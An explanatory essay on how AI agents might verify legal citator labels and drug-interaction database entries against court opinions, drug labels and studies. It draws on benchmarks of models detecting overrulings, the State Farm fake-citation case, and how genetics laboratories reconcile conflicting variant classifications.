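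They then told two models to treat a wrong answer as four times as bad as escalating, so the models should escalate when an answer has less than a 75% chance of being correct. The smaller Qwen3.5 model made the right choice 62.0% of the time without this information and 63.9% with it. When it could also reason at length before deciding, it was right 78.8% of the time. GPT-5-mini went from 64.7% to 87.1% with both changes. Training the Qwen model on worked examples of how to calculate the right choice brought it to nearly 100%, including on a kind of decision absent from its training.

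The trained model's result depended on the accuracy figure in its prompt. Without it, the model made up a figure and its score fell to about 84%. An agent choosing between two drug databases would have the same problem, since publishers do not say how often their entries are wrong. A hospital could roughly estimate this by having pharmacists review a few hundred disputed drug pairs from its own prescriptions and record how often the warning was justified.

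## Checking entries against the evidence behind them

When two databases repeat the same mistake, comparing them won't reveal it. An agent can catch the mistake by reading the documents the editors relied on, such as the court opinion behind a citator entry or the product label, study or case report behind a drug interaction entry. This takes longer than a second lookup, and it works only if the agent can get the document and interpret it correctly.

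### Reading the later opinion

In *Booth v. Maryland* (1987), the US Supreme Court barred two kinds of evidence from the sentencing stage of death penalty trials: evidence about the victim and the family's loss, and relatives' opinions of the crime, the defendant or the right sentence. In *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991), the Court overruled the first ban.

Suppose a victim's father plans to ask a jury for a death sentence. The defence lawyer's agent wants to cite *Booth* to stop him, but the citator lists it as overruled by *Payne*. The agent can check that entry as follows.

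1. The agent retrieves the full text of *Payne* and confirms that it has the final version, since courts sometimes withdraw opinions, as in the CorMedix case.
2. It finds every passage about *Booth* and notes who wrote it. Only the majority can overrule, and a dissenting judge may describe the damage more broadly than the majority intended.
3. It compares the rule that the majority rejected with the rule the lawyer needs. In a footnote, the *Payne* majority limited its holding to evidence about the victim and the family's loss. The label is accurate, but the part of *Booth* that the lawyer needs survives.
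4. It checks whether the later court had the power to overrule. An Oklahoma court once decided that *Payne* had implicitly overruled all of *Booth*. In *Bosse v. Oklahoma* (2016), the Supreme Court rejected this, because only the Supreme Court can overrule its own decisions.
5. It checks whether any court has since reversed or overruled the opinion it has just read.

The agent needs a citator again for the last step, so reading opinions supplements the database but doesn't replace it. Omissions are also harder to check than labels, because a missing entry leaves the agent no document to open. To find an omission, the agent would have to read every opinion that cites the case. Citators can list those opinions fairly reliably, since they are better at finding opinions than at interpreting them, but a well-known case may have thousands.

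### Whether models recognise an overruling

Early tests made the task easy by giving the model the relevant passage. In *LegalBench* (2023), a collection of legal tests for language models, the model must decide whether a short excerpt from an opinion overrules an earlier decision. An agent checking a citator has to find that excerpt first.

Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, gave the model whole opinions instead. They used 236 Supreme Court decisions, with a median length of 17,607 words, that expressly overruled earlier ones. In one test, the model had to name every case the opinion overruled. In another, it had to answer "true", "false" or "unknown" when asked whether the opinion overruled a named earlier case.

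| Model | Named every overruled case | Confirmed the overruling |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1% | 12% |
| Qwen3 (235 billion parameters) | 2% | 1% |

Three of the five models did worse on the second test, although it looks easier. Of the two best models, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "unknown" 131 times and wrongly answered "false" only five times, while GPT-5 answered "unknown" three times and wrongly answered "false" 55 times. An agent built on Gemini would have referred more than half the cases to a lawyer, and one built on GPT-5 would have told the lawyer that 55 overruled cases were still good law.

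In one error from the first test, a model named only *South Carolina v. Gathers* as overruled by *Payne*, which also overruled *Booth*. Older opinions were also harder. GPT-5 named the overruled cases for 82% of the decisions since 1954, 54% of those from 1882 to 1953, and 35% of the 17 earlier ones. An agent that mostly handles recent law would therefore do better than the overall score suggests.

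All these models date from 2025, and current ones would probably score higher. But *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a test of AI-written briefs, run by the legal AI company Harvey, in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside. In part of that test, the models could search real case law through CourtListener.

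The correct answer in the second test was always "true", so a model that never read the opinion could have scored 100%. A third test reversed the question and asked whether the earlier case had overruled the later one. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "false" every time, but a model could get that answer from the dates alone. Every opinion in the study overruled something, so the study didn't measure how often a model would wrongly find an overruling in an opinion that merely criticises a case. That error rate matters just as much, because most citator entries are right.

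Suppose the model flags 75% of wrong entries and 5% of correct ones. The table applies these rates to 1,000 entries, first with 5% of them wrong and then with 33% wrong, roughly Shepard's failure rate on negative treatment in Hellyer's study.

| | 5% of entries wrong | 33% of entries wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Errors with no check | 50 | 330 |
| Errors if the agent follows its own reading | 60 | 116 |
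| Errors if a person settles each conflict correctly | 13 | 83 |
| Conflicts for the person to settle | 85 | 281 |

An agent that overrides a good database's entries based on its own reading makes things worse. It does better to pass the conflict to a person, along with the passage that caused it. It could reasonably trust its own reading more on negative treatments, where citators make most of their mistakes.

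### Reading the label, the study and the case report

Suppose a drug database warns against taking triazolam, a sleeping pill, with any azole antifungal. The agent can check this warning against up to three kinds of document.

The first is the manufacturer's label, which regulators approve. In *Consensus Recommendations for Systematic Evaluation of Drug–Drug Interaction Evidence*, Scheife, Hines and colleagues (2015) thought that most of the pre-approval interaction studies described in American labels were well designed. They were less satisfied with the labels of older generic drugs, and they did not think a database should always follow a label, even one that forbids a combination. For example, the label for sildenafil (Viagra) forbids it for anyone who takes nitrates (a group of heart medicines), even intermittently. But according to Tilson, Hines and colleagues, in *Recommendations for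 Selecting Drug-Drug Interactions for Clinical Decision Support*, there is evidence that a patient can take nitroglycerin, a nitrate, 24 hours after a dose of sildenafil.

The second is a study of how one drug changes the amount of the other in the blood. The agent should check which drugs the researchers tested, because an entry for a whole class may rest on tests of one or two members. Among the azoles, itraconazole raises a patient's total exposure to triazolam 27-fold and ketoconazole raises it 22-fold, but fluconazole raises it only 4.4-fold. The warning is too broad if it treats all three alike, but the agent should still keep it for fluconazole, because exposure more than quadruples.

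The third is a case report, in which a doctor describes a patient who fell ill after taking both drugs. Scheife and colleagues recommend judging such reports with the Drug Interaction Probability Scale, a list of ten questions. The questions include whether the timing fits, whether the problem went away when the patient stopped the second drug and came back when they restarted it, and whether anything else could have caused it. A model can look for the answers in the report, but many reports don't include them.

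An agent that checks a database entry only against the drug label may find the same mistake there. Scheife and colleagues warn that case reports later shown to be wrong have put false information into both labels and databases, where it is very difficult to correct. If the label and the entry both rest on one patient, the agent has to go back to the original report to discover this.

Labels are more useful for finding omissions. If a database has no entry for a pair, the agent can still read the interaction sections of both labels. A patient on ten medicines has 45 pairs but only ten labels, so a model can easily read them all. This would catch an interaction that the database's editors had overlooked or not yet added, but only if a manufacturer had reported it.

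### Where the documents run out

Many interactions have little evidence behind them beyond a few case reports. SFINX, an interaction database designed for Sweden and Finland, has a separate evidence level, zero, for potentially dangerous interactions that researchers have not documented in clinical studies and probably never will. An agent that required a study before it believed a warning would dismiss these warnings.

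Editors also disagree about evidence grades, so a grade can't replace the documents behind it. In *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy*, all three databases gave the same evidence grade to 49 of the 107 interactions they shared (46%). Some editors may have seen evidence that others have not. Coumau and colleagues list unpublished data from pharmaceutical companies among databases' sources, and an agent can't open those data.

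Journals charge for many of the published studies, so an agent without a subscription may see only the abstract, which often leaves out the dose or the kind of patient. Court opinions are easier to get, though Demir and Canbaz found that CourtListener does not hold them all.

Even a complete set of studies may not show what will happen to one patient. The effect of an interaction on drug levels can vary four- to six-fold from person to person, according to Scheife and colleagues, so the average in the entry may be far from the effect in that patient.

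### Entries that carry their sources

An agent can check an entry against its source only if the publisher includes the source with the entry. Citators do this by design, because each label names the later opinion. Interaction databases vary. ABDATA, the German database mentioned earlier, records the documents behind each interaction and rates the evidence from "well documented" to "insufficient information", as *Analysis of drug-drug interactions between psychiatric drugs* describes. A publisher that opened its database to agents could send four things with every reply:

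| What the reply includes | What the agent or a reviewer can check |
|---|---|
| A link to the opinion, label or study | Whether the document supports the entry |
| The date when an editor last reviewed the entry | Whether a newer label or decision has appeared since |
| The evidence grade, with the reason for it | Whether the entry rests on a trial or on one patient |
| A record of the lookup, with the database, its version, the query and the time | Whether the lookup took place, and where |

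A lawsuit in Los Angeles shows why the fourth matters. A homeowner had sued State Farm over repairs after a fire, and her lawyers found that the insurer's filings cited cases that did not exist. CalMatters' *State Farm defense lawyers admit AI generated fake cases in LA lawsuit* quotes the court papers that followed in August 2026. Jacquelene Robinson, one of State Farm's outside lawyers, confirmed seven nonexistent citations across eight filings, along with wrong case names and quotations that the cited decisions did not contain.

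Robinson had used Irys, an AI tool for lawyers. She wrote that she had mistakenly thought it was tied to her firm's Westlaw subscription and performed an internal citation check. The lead trial lawyer, Kenneth Katel, said he had not known anyone had used AI.

According to Brinsa's August 2026 blog post *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers*, Irys's current documentation describes a case search that runs on CourtListener and a separate function that checks citations. It is unclear which version Robinson used or whether she ran the check. If the tool had printed the database name and lookup time beside each citation, she would have seen that Westlaw was not among the databases and that seven citations had nothing beside them.

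Courts have started to ask lawyers for something similar. In late May 2026, the Florida Supreme Court amended its rules to require whoever signs a filing to verify that the authorities it cites "exist and are accurately cited", as UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports. A signature is weaker than a log, because a lawyer with Robinson's mistaken belief could have signed in good faith.

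### What the free tools check

Anyone can now check for free whether a case exists by using Citation Lookup, a page from Free Law Project, the non-profit behind CourtListener. It takes one citation at a time and opens the case. Developers can check a whole brief through a separate interface, which compares its citations with more than 18 million in CourtListener and flags those it can't find. An AI assistant can also search the archive through the MCP connector described earlier.

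These tools do not check whether a case supports the point a lawyer cites it for. Hicks, who wrote the November 2026 account for Free Law Project, says that this still takes a careful reading. She refers readers to a commercial citator to find out whether a court has overturned the case, because Free Law Project is still building its own. In the State Farm filings, Citation Lookup would have exposed the seven invented cases at once. It would also have brought up the real cases that Robinson misquoted, but someone would have had to check the quotations against them.

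Fake cases are common enough to justify the effort of checking that a case exists. Hicks cites a public database of more than 2,000 court decisions worldwide that involve material invented by AI, over 800 of them involving licensed lawyers. But this check shows only that a case exists, so an overruled case would still pass.

### Agreeing on how to judge the evidence

If a source check shows that two publishers read the same evidence differently, an agent can settle the matter only for its own user, but the publishers could settle it for everyone. In 2013 and 2014, Daniel Malone's group at the University of Arizona brought together experts from universities, hospitals, government agencies and the database publishers to work out how to do that.

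The group that Scheife led proposed an instrument called DRIVE, which sorts the evidence for an interaction into a few simple categories and sets out when editors may reason from one drug to another. Class-wide entries are usually justified when two drugs have similar or opposite effects on the body, as two blood thinners do, but rarely when one drug changes how the body breaks down the other, as the antifungal example shows. The group wanted editors to judge a label's claims by the same criteria as a published study. In 2015 the instrument still needed testing.

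The group also showed how entries could be more useful to prescribers. Common antidepressants and anti-inflammatory painkillers both raise the risk of stomach bleeding. Taking them together would cause about one extra bleed for every 179 high-risk patients, such as elderly people or those who have bled before, and one for every 645 low-risk patients. Those figures are much more useful than the word "moderate" to a doctor, or to an agent with access to the patient's record. For most interactions, however, nobody has more than a rough estimate.

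In 2016, Tilson and colleagues recommended that each entry include seven items: how serious the harm is, what happens to the patient, how often it happens, what raises or lowers the risk, how the interaction works, what to do about it, and the evidence, with links to the original studies. They also advised publishers to use no more than three grades and to reserve "contraindicated" for the few combinations that no patient should ever take.

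At the time, they wrote, the publishers' editors had no process for reaching consensus. Their main proposal was a publicly funded national panel that would keep one standard list, update it at least once a year, and let any pharmacist or doctor petition for a change. They expected money to be the main obstacle. It is unclear whether anyone ever set up the panel, and comparisons published since still show wide disagreement.

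### How genetics laboratories settled conflicts

Clinical genetics has made more progress on a similar problem. When a laboratory finds an unusual variant in a patient's gene, it classifies the variant as pathogenic (disease-causing), likely pathogenic, of uncertain significance, likely benign or benign. Doctors use the result to diagnose illness and decide whether relatives need testing. As with drug interactions, the evidence is often limited, and laboratories often disagree.

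In 2015, two professional bodies published common criteria for classifying genetic variants. Amendola, Jarvik and colleagues tested these criteria on 99 variants in *Performance of ACMG-AMP Variant-Interpretation Guidelines among Nine Laboratories* (2016). All nine laboratories classified nine of the variants, and three laboratories classified each of the other 90. The laboratories agreed on 34% of the variants whether they used their own methods or the new criteria. After discussing the cases and reviewing the criteria in detail, they agreed on 71%.

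So a shared standard did not help by itself. Caleshu and Ashley (2016) explain in *Taming the genome* that laboratories applied the same rule differently or disagreed about whether a case met it. They also suspect that the laboratories may have picked unusually difficult variants, which would make the 34% too low. After the discussions, only 5% of the variants still had disagreements likely to affect a patient's care.

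Harrison, Dolinsky and colleagues (2017), in *Clinical Laboratories Collaborate to Resolve Differences in Variant Interpretations Submitted to ClinVar*, tried the same approach on real patients' results. ClinVar is a public archive run by the US National Institutes of Health, where laboratories post their variant classifications and anyone can see when they conflict. Four laboratories compared the 6,169 variants that at least two of them had classified. They agreed on 88.3%, counting "pathogenic" and "likely pathogenic" as one answer and the two benign categories as another.

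That left 724 conflicts. The laboratories re-examined 242 of them, shared their unpublished data and resolved 211 (87%), which raised their overall agreement to 91.7%. For 100 of the resolved conflicts, they recorded what had caused the difference:

| Cause of the conflict | Share |
|---|---|
| One laboratory's classification predated its current criteria | 36% |
| One laboratory held data that the other had not seen | 33% |
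| A laboratory had already changed its classification but not told ClinVar | 17% |
| The laboratories used or weighed public data differently | 14% |

More than half of these conflicts came from outdated entries, which one laboratory could have fixed alone. If interaction databases are similar, publishers could resolve many of their disagreements without negotiating, by rechecking their oldest entries.

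When the laboratories resolved a conflict, they often became less certain. Of the 116 re-examined conflicts that could have affected a patient's care, they resolved 92, 68 of them by settling on "uncertain significance". Editors of drug interaction databases who compared their evidence might also find very little support for many of their confident grades.

The remaining 31 conflicts persisted even though both sides had the same data. Most were about how to weigh laboratory experiments or the variant's frequency in the population. But in eight of the 24 most serious conflicts, one laboratory had counted a reputable source's verdict as evidence that the variant was harmful, and the other had not. An AI agent checking drug interactions does the same as the first laboratory when it treats a second database's entry as confirmation without looking at the evidence behind it.

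Each laboratory spent an estimated one to two hours per variant. If drug pairs took as long, Micromedex and Drugs.com would need 150 to 300 hours between them to settle the 75 pairs in the Bangkok study that only one of them rated major or contraindicated. Settling every disputed pair in their full databases would be impractical, so they would have to start with the pairs that doctors prescribe most. The next stage of the variant project, which covered 41 laboratories and 24,445 variants, made a comparable choice, giving priority to variants on which at least two-thirds of the laboratories agreed and one was the outlier (Harrison 2018).

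Neither genetics study shows that the agreed answers were correct. Caleshu and Ashley make this point, and it applies more strongly to databases that agents compare with one another. Once publishers have reconciled an entry, any mistake left in it will be in all of their databases, and a second lookup can no longer reveal it. Reconciliation is probably still worthwhile if it removes many more errors than it spreads, but it makes the link to the original study more important.

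### Why publishers have less reason to reconcile

Everyone on Harrison's team worked for a genetics laboratory that charges for its tests, so commercial interest doesn't rule out this kind of cooperation. Interaction publishers are in a different position, partly because of what they sell. A laboratory sells tests and loses little by posting its classification of a variant. The publishers sell the entries themselves, which a public archive would make available for free.

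ClinVar also makes conflicts visible. *Rapid communication of efforts to resolve differences or update variant interpretations* (Rehm, 2018) describes how a laboratory that sees its classification marked as conflicting contacts the other laboratory and exchanges case data. Pharmacists have no equivalent place to see that Lexicomp and Micromedex differ, and neither publisher receives an alert. ClinVar entries don't always include the evidence behind them, though. Only two of the laboratories compared in *Consistency of BRCA1 and BRCA2 Variant Classifications Among Clinical Diagnostic Laboratories* included it in their submissions.

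Publishers lengthen their lists for fear of lawsuits, and the same fear gives them a reason not to settle a conflict by dropping an entry. Greenberg and Ridgely (2011), in *Clinical Decision Support and Malpractice Risk*, argued that vendors might therefore resist efforts to trim alerts. That could backfire, because doctors who ignore or switch off excessive alerts may increase their own legal risk. In a longer article the following year, Ridgely and Greenberg thought vendors unlikely to produce the shorter list that doctors need. Tilson and colleagues hoped that a national list would solve this, since a publisher that followed it could defend leaving out a drug pair.

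Even a publisher willing to check its entries against the evidence would need people to do it. Pharmacy Times' *Drug Interaction Information* attributes some of the disagreement between references to a shortage of analysts who know the interaction literature well. Language models might now do part of this work, such as finding new studies or spotting an entry whose only source is one case report.

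Citator publishers have less reason not to check their labels, because the evidence for every label is a court opinion and one careful reader can settle most conflicts. But LexisNexis advertises the differences between Shepard's and KeyCite, and reconciling the two would remove a selling point. Outsiders may check the labels before the publishers do. Free Law Project is testing its citator against a benchmark of good and bad law that it built with more than 80 volunteer legal experts, and it could test the commercial citators' labels the same way if their publishers allowed it.
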